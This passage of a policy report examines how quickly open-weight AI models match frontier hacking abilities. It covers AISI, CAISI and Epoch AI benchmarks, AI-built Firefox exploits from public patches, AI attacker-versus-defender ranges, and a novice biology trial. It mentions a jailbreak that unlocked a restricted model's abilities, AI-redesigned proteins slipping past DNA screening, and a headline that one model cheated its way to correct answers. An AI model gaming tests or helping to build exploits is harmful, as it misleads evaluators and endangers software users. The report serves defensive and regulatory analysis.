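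Defenders have since made good use of fuzzers. In 2016, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests open-source software and privately reports flaws to its maintainers. By May 2025, according to Google, the service had helped them find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs the service had found. They concluded that developers often fixed bugs quickly, though surges of reports could surprise them.

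These gains depended on more than the tool. Google paid for the computing, maintainers could test new code soon after writing it, and a single repair could protect everyone who installed it. The totals count repairs, and nobody knows how many attacks those repairs prevented. AI-driven bug finding in 2026 puts more pressure on maintainers, who still have to check and repair what the models find.

### What carries over to AI

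Officials relaxed the limits on supercomputers and encryption, and OpenAI released GPT-2, without first establishing that society's defences had improved. OSS-Fuzz is good evidence that defenders can benefit from a tool that also helps attackers, but fuzzers were not under a limit. These cases therefore provide little precedent for replacing a capability threshold with resilience.

Goodman and colleagues' method would still suit AI quite well. A regulator could estimate what level of AI capability is already beyond control and which dangerous tasks require more than that. If no dangerous task required more, restricting models would achieve nothing, however poor the country's defences were. The regulator would need better evidence than officials had in 1996, and would have to repeat the estimates more often than the yearly schedule Goodman and colleagues recommended.

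AI spreads faster than supercomputers did. The computing speed that required an export licence for China in 1996 took about eight years to become normal in a desktop computer, whereas the Brown researchers copied GPT-2 in six months. Governments can sometimes recover hardware, but they can't recover published model weights. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that China returned a computer that had reached a military research institute without a licence, and that Russia agreed, after two years of negotiations, to move 16 IBM machines out of a nuclear weapons laboratory.

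The older technologies also left more time to correct mistakes. Building an advanced nuclear weapon took test data, materials and skilled engineers as well as a fast computer, and the Department of Energy found that personal computers were already adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state was likely to attempt. OpenAI could release a version of GPT-2 and watch what happened because a few fake articles would do limited damage. Releasing a model and watching for misuse may also be reasonable for some hacking abilities, if defenders can detect early attacks and repair the software. It is much less suitable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because no one might notice the misuse until the outbreak had begun.

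## Benchmark studies of how long a capability stays scarce

Outsiders took six months to copy GPT-2, but that was only one model. Several organisations now estimate the delay more systematically by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

### How to measure a lag

Evaluators start with an open model and look backwards. They test it, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same test, and count the months between the two releases:

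lag = open model's release date − release date of the first closed model to match its score

If an open model from June does as well as a closed one from February, the lag is four months.

Estimates of how long a capability stays scarce depend on the benchmark and on how close two scores must be to count as equal. They also depend on which dates are used, because a developer may announce a model, open it to customers and publish its weights in three different months.

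Researchers can measure how long open models take to match closed ones only for abilities that open models have already reached. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in January, and a new one scores 80 in April. In May an open model scores 40, so the lag for that score is four months. But nobody can know in May how long the score of 80 will stay scarce. If no open model reaches it until December, its lag will be eight months, twice the lag measured in May.

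### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in these abilities. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

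The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years of it, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

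Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, but the expert level had only eight tasks, so each task changes the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

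The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The main range, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step corporate network attack that Anterola and colleagues proposed as a threshold. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model itself, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag was longer than GLM-5.2's.

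AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it loses track of a long plan. But a criminal has to complete a sequence of steps to break into a company, so the ranges are closer to the harm regulators fear.

A single release can change these estimates. In Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, the AISI official Andrew Strait put the lag at five to seven months in early June, before GLM-5.2 came out. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. (CAISI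 is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times in ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Both models would cross a threshold that required only one success, even though Mythos Preview was far more reliable.

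A shorter lag also does not always mean that open models are closer in ability. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this time had doubled every 4.7 months at the frontier since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind, about a third as long.

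### Three more estimates

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into a single score, using a method inspired by item response theory. This statistical technique estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so evaluators can compare models given somewhat different tests. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, according to CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026). If one model has an even chance, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91 per cent chance.

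By this measure, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of roughly four months.

Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into an index called the Cyber ECI. Its *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model on the index and trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months for open models, using 291 tasks to measure how long a task models could handle.

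| Evaluator | Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | Length of task | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined benchmarks | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

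The figures conflict more than the table suggests. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it placed the model level with the closed frontier of January or February 2026. CAISI and AISI had already placed the older GLM-5.2 at February's level on narrow tasks. Yet Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the new model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on benchmarks for exploiting flaws. The evaluators must be measuring somewhat different skills.

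Benchmarks differ in how much room they leave at the top. Epoch AI notes that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so both models scored near the maximum and the gap between them hardly showed. An open model can appear to have caught up for the same reason. Epoch AI's index includes newer and harder tests, which may be why it shows a longer lag. AISI checked its own result by giving models its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, and the same closed models remained the closest matches.

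Open models also seem to do relatively well on short problems and worse on long operations, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's tests. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. In separate tests, leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

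Evaluators also choose how much computation and which tools to give each model. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes another test, in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and a Claude Opus model with purpose-built tools solved 35. The tools may explain some of that difference. AISI did not tune its setup for open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

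The lag in general ability does not reliably predict the lag in hacking. Epoch AI estimated a general lag of four months for early 2026, shorter than its estimate for hacking. CAISI found a longer lag in general ability than in hacking, judging GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

A regulator planning defences should probably assume that a capability will stay scarce for about four months. If the true figure is seven, the defenders will finish early, but planning for seven months when the true figure is four would leave them exposed for three months.

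### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

One capability can be traced from its restricted release to its free release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI judged the model a step up from earlier frontier models. It was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic gave access only to companies such as Microsoft and Apple and to more than 40 other organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own software before a similar model became widely available.

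On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen also report a delay of about two weeks, which would put the release of the weights at around 28 August.

| End point | Days since 7 April | Months |
|---|---|---|
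| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, 14 August | 129 | 4.2 |
| Planned release of the weights, about 28 August | 143 | 4.7 |
| Last day of August | 146 | 4.8 |

The second row is the best estimate of the adaptation buffer, because only selected partners had GLM-5.3 at first. It uses the planned release date, but *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) also places the release in August. Anthropic had tested the open weights by 1 October, so the buffer was shorter than six months even if the release was late. Z.ai's own delay accounted for about a tenth of the buffer.

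The evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up comes mainly from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model must build a working attack. There are 41 flaws, all from after 2023. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts (13.7 per cent) and GLM-5.3 in 50 (12.2 per cent). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about ten successes through chance alone, so a gap of six is no reason to think that Mythos Preview was better at this task.

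GLM-5.3 had also clearly surpassed some models from early 2026. On 100 tasks from another Anthropic benchmark, it took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of cases, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did.

But GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview in everything. Epoch AI's broader index apparently put it at the level of models released before Mythos Preview, and Irregular's results suggest that it still struggled with long attacks. The 4.7-month buffer therefore applies to turning browser flaws into working attacks. The buffer may have been longer for breaking into a whole network unaided.

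Meanwhile, the frontier had advanced. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. These scores are much higher than Anthropic's success rates because ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32 per cent without gaining full control of its target in any of the 41 tasks. Because GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5, a threshold tied to the frontier might have exempted it in August, but an absolute threshold set at Mythos Preview's ability to attack browsers would have covered it.

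The speed of Z.ai's progress would have been hard to predict. Z.ai writes that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. A regulator who watched only for new base models would have missed the change.

Some defenders could make more use of the 4.7 months than others. The selected organisations could search for flaws with Mythos Preview from April, and Anthropic had the model earlier. A hospital outside the programme could only install the fixes that others produced. In the earlier worked example, the self-updating software needed under three months to become safe enough, so 4.7 months would suffice. Water plants that replaced their equipment over ten years would replace only about 4 per cent of it in that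 time.

### Falling costs

An ability also becomes less scarce as it gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or 2.4-fold every four months at a steady rate.

AISI's hacking tests give a similar figure for one pair of models. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a drop by a factor of about 2.5. The cost fell much more between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from $12.50 to $0.28 in five months. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker who rents computers to run an open model might pay more or less. Tasks that both models always solve are likely to be among the easier ones, so the cost of the hardest attacks may be falling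 more slowly.

A full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed at a task it has previously failed. Suppose that GLM-5.3's 50 successes on ExploitBench came from ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws. If every attempt had the same 12 per cent chance of success, ten attempts at a flaw would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one success. But the model would also have 50 successes if it exploited five flaws every time and never exploited the other 36, in which case repeated attempts would add nothing.

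Human labor may become a larger expense than running the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack on Chrome. The model ran for eight hours, which cost $20.40, and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. This was a single success by professional researchers, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

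### Test networks and real attackers

All these lags compare models under test conditions, and real networks are harder to attack. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. It also has a built-in path to the goal, which a real network may not have. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it and gives it initial access. If stealth proved especially difficult for open models, their lag against well-defended companies would be longer than their lag on the range.

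What a model remembers from training can also distort the results. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking it to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Sometimes the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found, but it could also reveal the answer. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so it is unclear whether memory makes the lag look shorter or longer.

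The tests measure what a model can do, which may differ from what its users can get it to do. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the external safeguards on American closed models to find their full ability, but the public gets the versions with safeguards. A criminal whose requests a closed model refuses may first get practical access to an ability through an open release, however long that ability has existed. But if the jailbreak that led to the June export order gave users of Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, as the US government said, some people could have had those abilities two months before Z.ai published its weights.

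The date of an open release also doesn't establish when attackers begin to use the model, since they must first hear about it and be able to run it. A benchmark lag is therefore more useful for deciding when defenders should be ready than for predicting when attacks will increase.

### The missing figure for biology

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent estimate of the lag for biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and the lag does differ between existing benchmarks. Open models trailed by about four months in Epoch AI's general index but by about seven months in a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

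Measuring a lag for biology would also be much slower. A computer can check thousands of attempted hacks, but biological uplift depends on what people manage to do with a model's advice. Researchers would have to repeat their trials with novices for each important release, open or closed. If the lag is as short as four months, the next open model might be released before the results arrive.

A written test of biological knowledge would be quicker, but an open model could match a closed one on it without helping a novice as much in the lab. Specialised models also complicate the comparison, because a small open model for designing proteins might do something that no general-purpose closed model had done. The lag for that ability would be zero, leaving no buffer.

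## Controlled experiments on attack and defence

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do alone against a target that has no active defences. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran experiments closer to real conditions. Some tested models against up-to-date browsers or defended networks, and one gave models to beginners in a biology laboratory.

### Attacks built from published repairs

When a software maker repairs a flaw, anyone who can read the changed code can try to work out what was wrong. The patch gap is the time between when attackers can see a repair and when users receive it. Mozilla publishes repairs to its Firefox browser in the source code before it ships the version containing them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these repairs as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaw.

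Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested for Epoch AI whether the open-weight GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. They gave the model a recent version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

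GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 because Ament and colleagues also had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary trials. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of one more attack after that groundwork is done.

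Successive versions of a browser share most of their code, so the six versions tested are not six independent tests. The result is still troubling because the model chose the flaws itself and needed no expert guidance. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, but they otherwise behaved as a real attacker would.

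Anthropic had already run a similar test on its own models, using 18 recent patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that this took about 12 hours, and that the public model Opus 4.8 succeeded with only two of the patches. Mythos Preview finished its first attack within an hour of the patch's publication, 18 days before the patched version of Firefox shipped.

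Anthropic chose Firefox as a best case for defenders because the browser updates automatically and often. A second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Its source code is private, so the models had to compare the compiled programs before and after each repair. Mythos Preview still built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and no other model in the test built any.

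The two studies used different tasks, so they can't show exactly when open models caught up. But in Anthropic's test only a restricted model did this work well, and by October a free model could do it against a current browser.

### Why Firefox failed and Chrome held

Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have worked. These attempts aren't closely comparable to the attack on Chrome that GLM-5.3-Flash built in Anthropic's tests, because GLM-5.3-Flash started from publicly known flaws, while Epoch AI's model had to find flaws itself.

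We can't tell from the contrast which of Chrome's practices mattered, because nobody changed one practice while holding the others fixed. Frequent updates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both browsers now update weekly. The Firefox attacks are more informative, because some of them nearly failed.

On the most recent versions of Firefox, the flaw that GLM-5.3 found through a published fix gave it only limited control of the browser, and the remaining protections kept it away from the visitor's files. GLM-5.3 got past those protections with a second, unpublished flaw, which the model found again in every attempt, according to KIberblick. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

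Layers of protection therefore made that single repair more valuable. Every attack on the recent versions depended on the second flaw, so fixing it broke them all. Epoch AI expects later attacks to be substantially harder, but has not shown that they would fail. It also advises software makers not to publish repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

Releasing new versions faster also helps the defender, but only to a degree. The six versions were current for 40 days in total, an average of just under a week each. An attacker who needed 48 hours after a release would have had, on average, between four and five days left before the next one. If Mozilla released a version every two days, that attacker would always be too late, but one who needed only 12 hours would still have a day and a half.

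Keeping a repair private until the new version is ready removes the attacker's head start. This is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors work on public code. It also helps only until the release, because Anthropic's Windows test shows that a model can then work backwards from the finished program. From then on, users' safety depends on how soon they install the update. A company that takes a month to update its computers would gain little from the secrecy.

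Browsers are among the easiest products to update. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is most worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Epoch AI did not test whether GLM-5.3 could build equally cheap attacks on routers and phones, but if it could, attackers would have far longer to use them.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a hacker with a working attack would still have to plant the web page and get people to visit it. He takes this as a sign that several things must go right for the attacker before anyone suffers harm. That caution is fair, and Epoch AI itself makes no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. But criminals had ways of luring people to harmful websites long before AI, so the remaining steps may not delay them for long.

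### Networks with active defenders

Epoch AI's attacks ran in an offline environment. In a company, security staff might notice an intruder and respond. AISI's simulated networks had no such defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI planned to add software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity, and people or programs that respond in real time.

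*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that frontier AI systems could alter their attacks to get past some defences on individual machines, but the systems were far from reliable. They overlooked hidden ways in, did much better on some runs than on others, and struggled with long operations after the first break-in. They also left warning signs, which help defenders only if someone is watching for them.

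Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used AI for both attack and defence. They first ran an AI attacker against simulated networks in which nothing responded to the attack. They then repeated the attack with an AI defender that strengthened the machines' security, looked for intruders and reacted during the attack. The table shows the clearest comparisons.

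| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Attacker facing an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small network of 6 machines | Reached every target | Reached none |
| Larger network of 30 machines | Reached every target | Reached none |
| Military intelligence exercise | Took all 16 machines | Took none |
| Company network | Took 11 of 13 machines | Took about 6, at a third of the speed |

The first two rows give the result for the best of three ways of deploying the defender: a single agent at a bottleneck in the network, an agent on every machine, or one agent with full control over all the machines. In the last row, the defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45 per cent, but an intruder who holds six machines may already have achieved their goal.

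A smaller model, which an organisation could run on its own computers, was a poor attacker but often a good defender. On the first type of network, it protected as many targets as Claude Opus 4.6 and finished its initial work in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus. It did much worse on the company network. Although it detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus, it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same result as having no defender.

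That failure shows why detection and response need separate tests. It also shows a risk of putting an AI agent in charge of a live network, since an agent that can lock itself out might also lock out the staff. Before giving an agent full control, a hospital would want to know how often the agent interrupts ordinary work, which the number of captured machines doesn't measure.

The experiment covers only a few networks, and some sessions lasted just an hour, while a real intruder can wait weeks. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security products or simulated networks. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that AI can help defenders against an attacker who also has AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier study of attack-and-defence competitions that found no statistically significant advantage for either side.

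Defenders can also use models before an attack begins. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The exercise had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much the models added to what the staff would have found anyway. Still, even a body that specialises in testing AI for hacking ability had serious faults in its own configuration.

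### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the hacking experiments, a model does the work itself, whereas in biology a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind of assistance, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The participants were 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to have access to both AI models and the internet (77 people) or to the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

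The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so, as did five in the internet group.

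| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Only the result in the last row meets this standard. It is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions and is one of many comparisons in the study.

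The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half, from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. So the non-significant result doesn't show that the models made no difference.

Other measures suggest a small benefit. The AI group grew its cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of the steps were each completed by more of the AI group than of the other group. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered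 in advance.

The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner was unlikely to notice.

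### Mid-2025 evidence and late-2026 models

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about whether the models meaningfully helped a dangerous minority.

The main problem was that few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

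The models have also changed since the trial, most of which took place before GPT-5 came out. Participants got Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one obstacle the novices faced. It might help less with steps that require steady hands and practice, unless it could also watch the user work and correct them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention specialised biology models that already make fewer sequence errors.

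Users may improve too. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined attacker with a year to practise would probably get more help from the same model.

The work may have been easier in the trial than it would be for a real attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and they simplified some tasks. Participants also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. A malicious novice would have to obtain the supplies and complete the whole process without attracting attention, so even a clear benefit in the trial would not have translated directly into more attacks.

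The internet group, which served as the baseline, had no access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The trial therefore measured uplift over having no AI, and can't show how much a new model would add to the free ones already available.

The evidence also arrives slowly. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session. Anthropic already treats Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help with known biological weapons, and a trial of the 2025 models cannot confirm or refute that judgement. Only a larger trial with current models could do so, and regulators would have to decide what precautions to take while waiting for it.

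### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Experiments can also test biological defences directly. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. AI protein-design tools threaten this screening because they can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but the protein may still work.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, producing more than 70,000 variants. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four biosecurity screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

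The programs were good at recognising the original proteins but much less consistent with the redesigned ones, and some missed many of these. After software makers updated their programs, they detected on average about 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. This is a success for resilience because the defence improved without any restriction on the design tools.

The remaining 3 per cent could still matter. If each redesigned order had an independent 3 per cent chance of escaping detection, a customer who placed ten would have a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one through. But that customer would probably set off nine or ten alarms. The defence would depend on whether somebody investigated those alarms and whether companies told one another about suspicious customers.

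The detection rate also rests on computer predictions about the variants, so nobody knows how many of those that escaped detection would have been harmful, or how many of the others would have worked. The test covered only single proteins, so it does not show how well the programs would detect an attempt to build a whole virus from small pieces ordered separately. The software makers will have to repeat the exercise as design tools improve.

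### Copying a repair and supplying a defence

The screening update and the Firefox repair are both software, so once somebody has written the improvement, another copy costs almost nothing. Mozilla could offer the repair in version 159.0 to all of Firefox's roughly 200 million users on the same day.

A software repair also removes the flaw, so an attacker who relied on it has to find another, however capable their model is. Updated screening makes the dangerous protein harder to obtain from companies that use the software, but the protein remains just as dangerous. If one supplier doesn't install the update, or accepts an order despite a warning, the other suppliers' screening may be wasted. By contrast, a Firefox user who installs the repair removes that flaw from their own computer even if other users don't install it.

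Later biological defences, such as masks and vaccines, depend still more on physical supply. Somebody has to make, store and deliver them, and people have to agree to use them.

Publishing a software repair can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. The *Science* team faced a similar problem and put its most sensitive data under controlled access. This would be harder for Mozilla, because only a few companies need the details of DNA screening, while a browser maker has to distribute its repaired program to everyone, including attackers.

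Defenders also learn much faster in software than in biology. Epoch AI could repeat its test on six Firefox versions within weeks and see each time whether the attack worked. The biology trial took eight weeks to produce nine successes on its main measure. Software makers can learn fairly quickly whether a new practice stops attacks by current models. For biological weapons, a regulator who relaxed a capability limit because defences had improved might have no comparable evidence until much later.

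## Records of defensive programmes in software and biology

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, it put the successor model into a product that scans customers' code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

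### What Mozilla did with early access

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could turn such a flaw into a working attack, and most attackers would need to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection.

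Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The new model, Mythos Preview, was only part of the reason. Mozilla had already built a system in which a model runs code to check the possible bugs it finds, which removes most false alarms. Engineers had connected this system to their existing process for discarding duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping repairs, so they could swap in Mythos Preview as soon as they got it. Even then, more than 100 people contributed code, and few open-source projects have that many people available.

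Some of Mozilla's older defensive work also helped. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's protections by altering certain internal objects, so Mozilla locked those objects by default. Mozilla's logs record many failed attempts by the AI to use the same method.

New flaws kept turning up. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed another 167, 108 of them high-severity. Tamindir warns against comparing this number with those for earlier releases, because Mozilla now gives each memory flaw it finds its own CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), whereas it used to group them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that software makers don't have to register flaws they discover themselves, so the number of CVEs is a poor measure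 of security.

Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox in April, but this did not prevent GLM-5.3's attacks on the browser that autumn. The attacker needed only one or two of the flaws that remained. The repairs may well have made attacks slower or more expensive. Testing this would require running the same model against a version of Firefox without the repairs.

### Where open-source findings pile up

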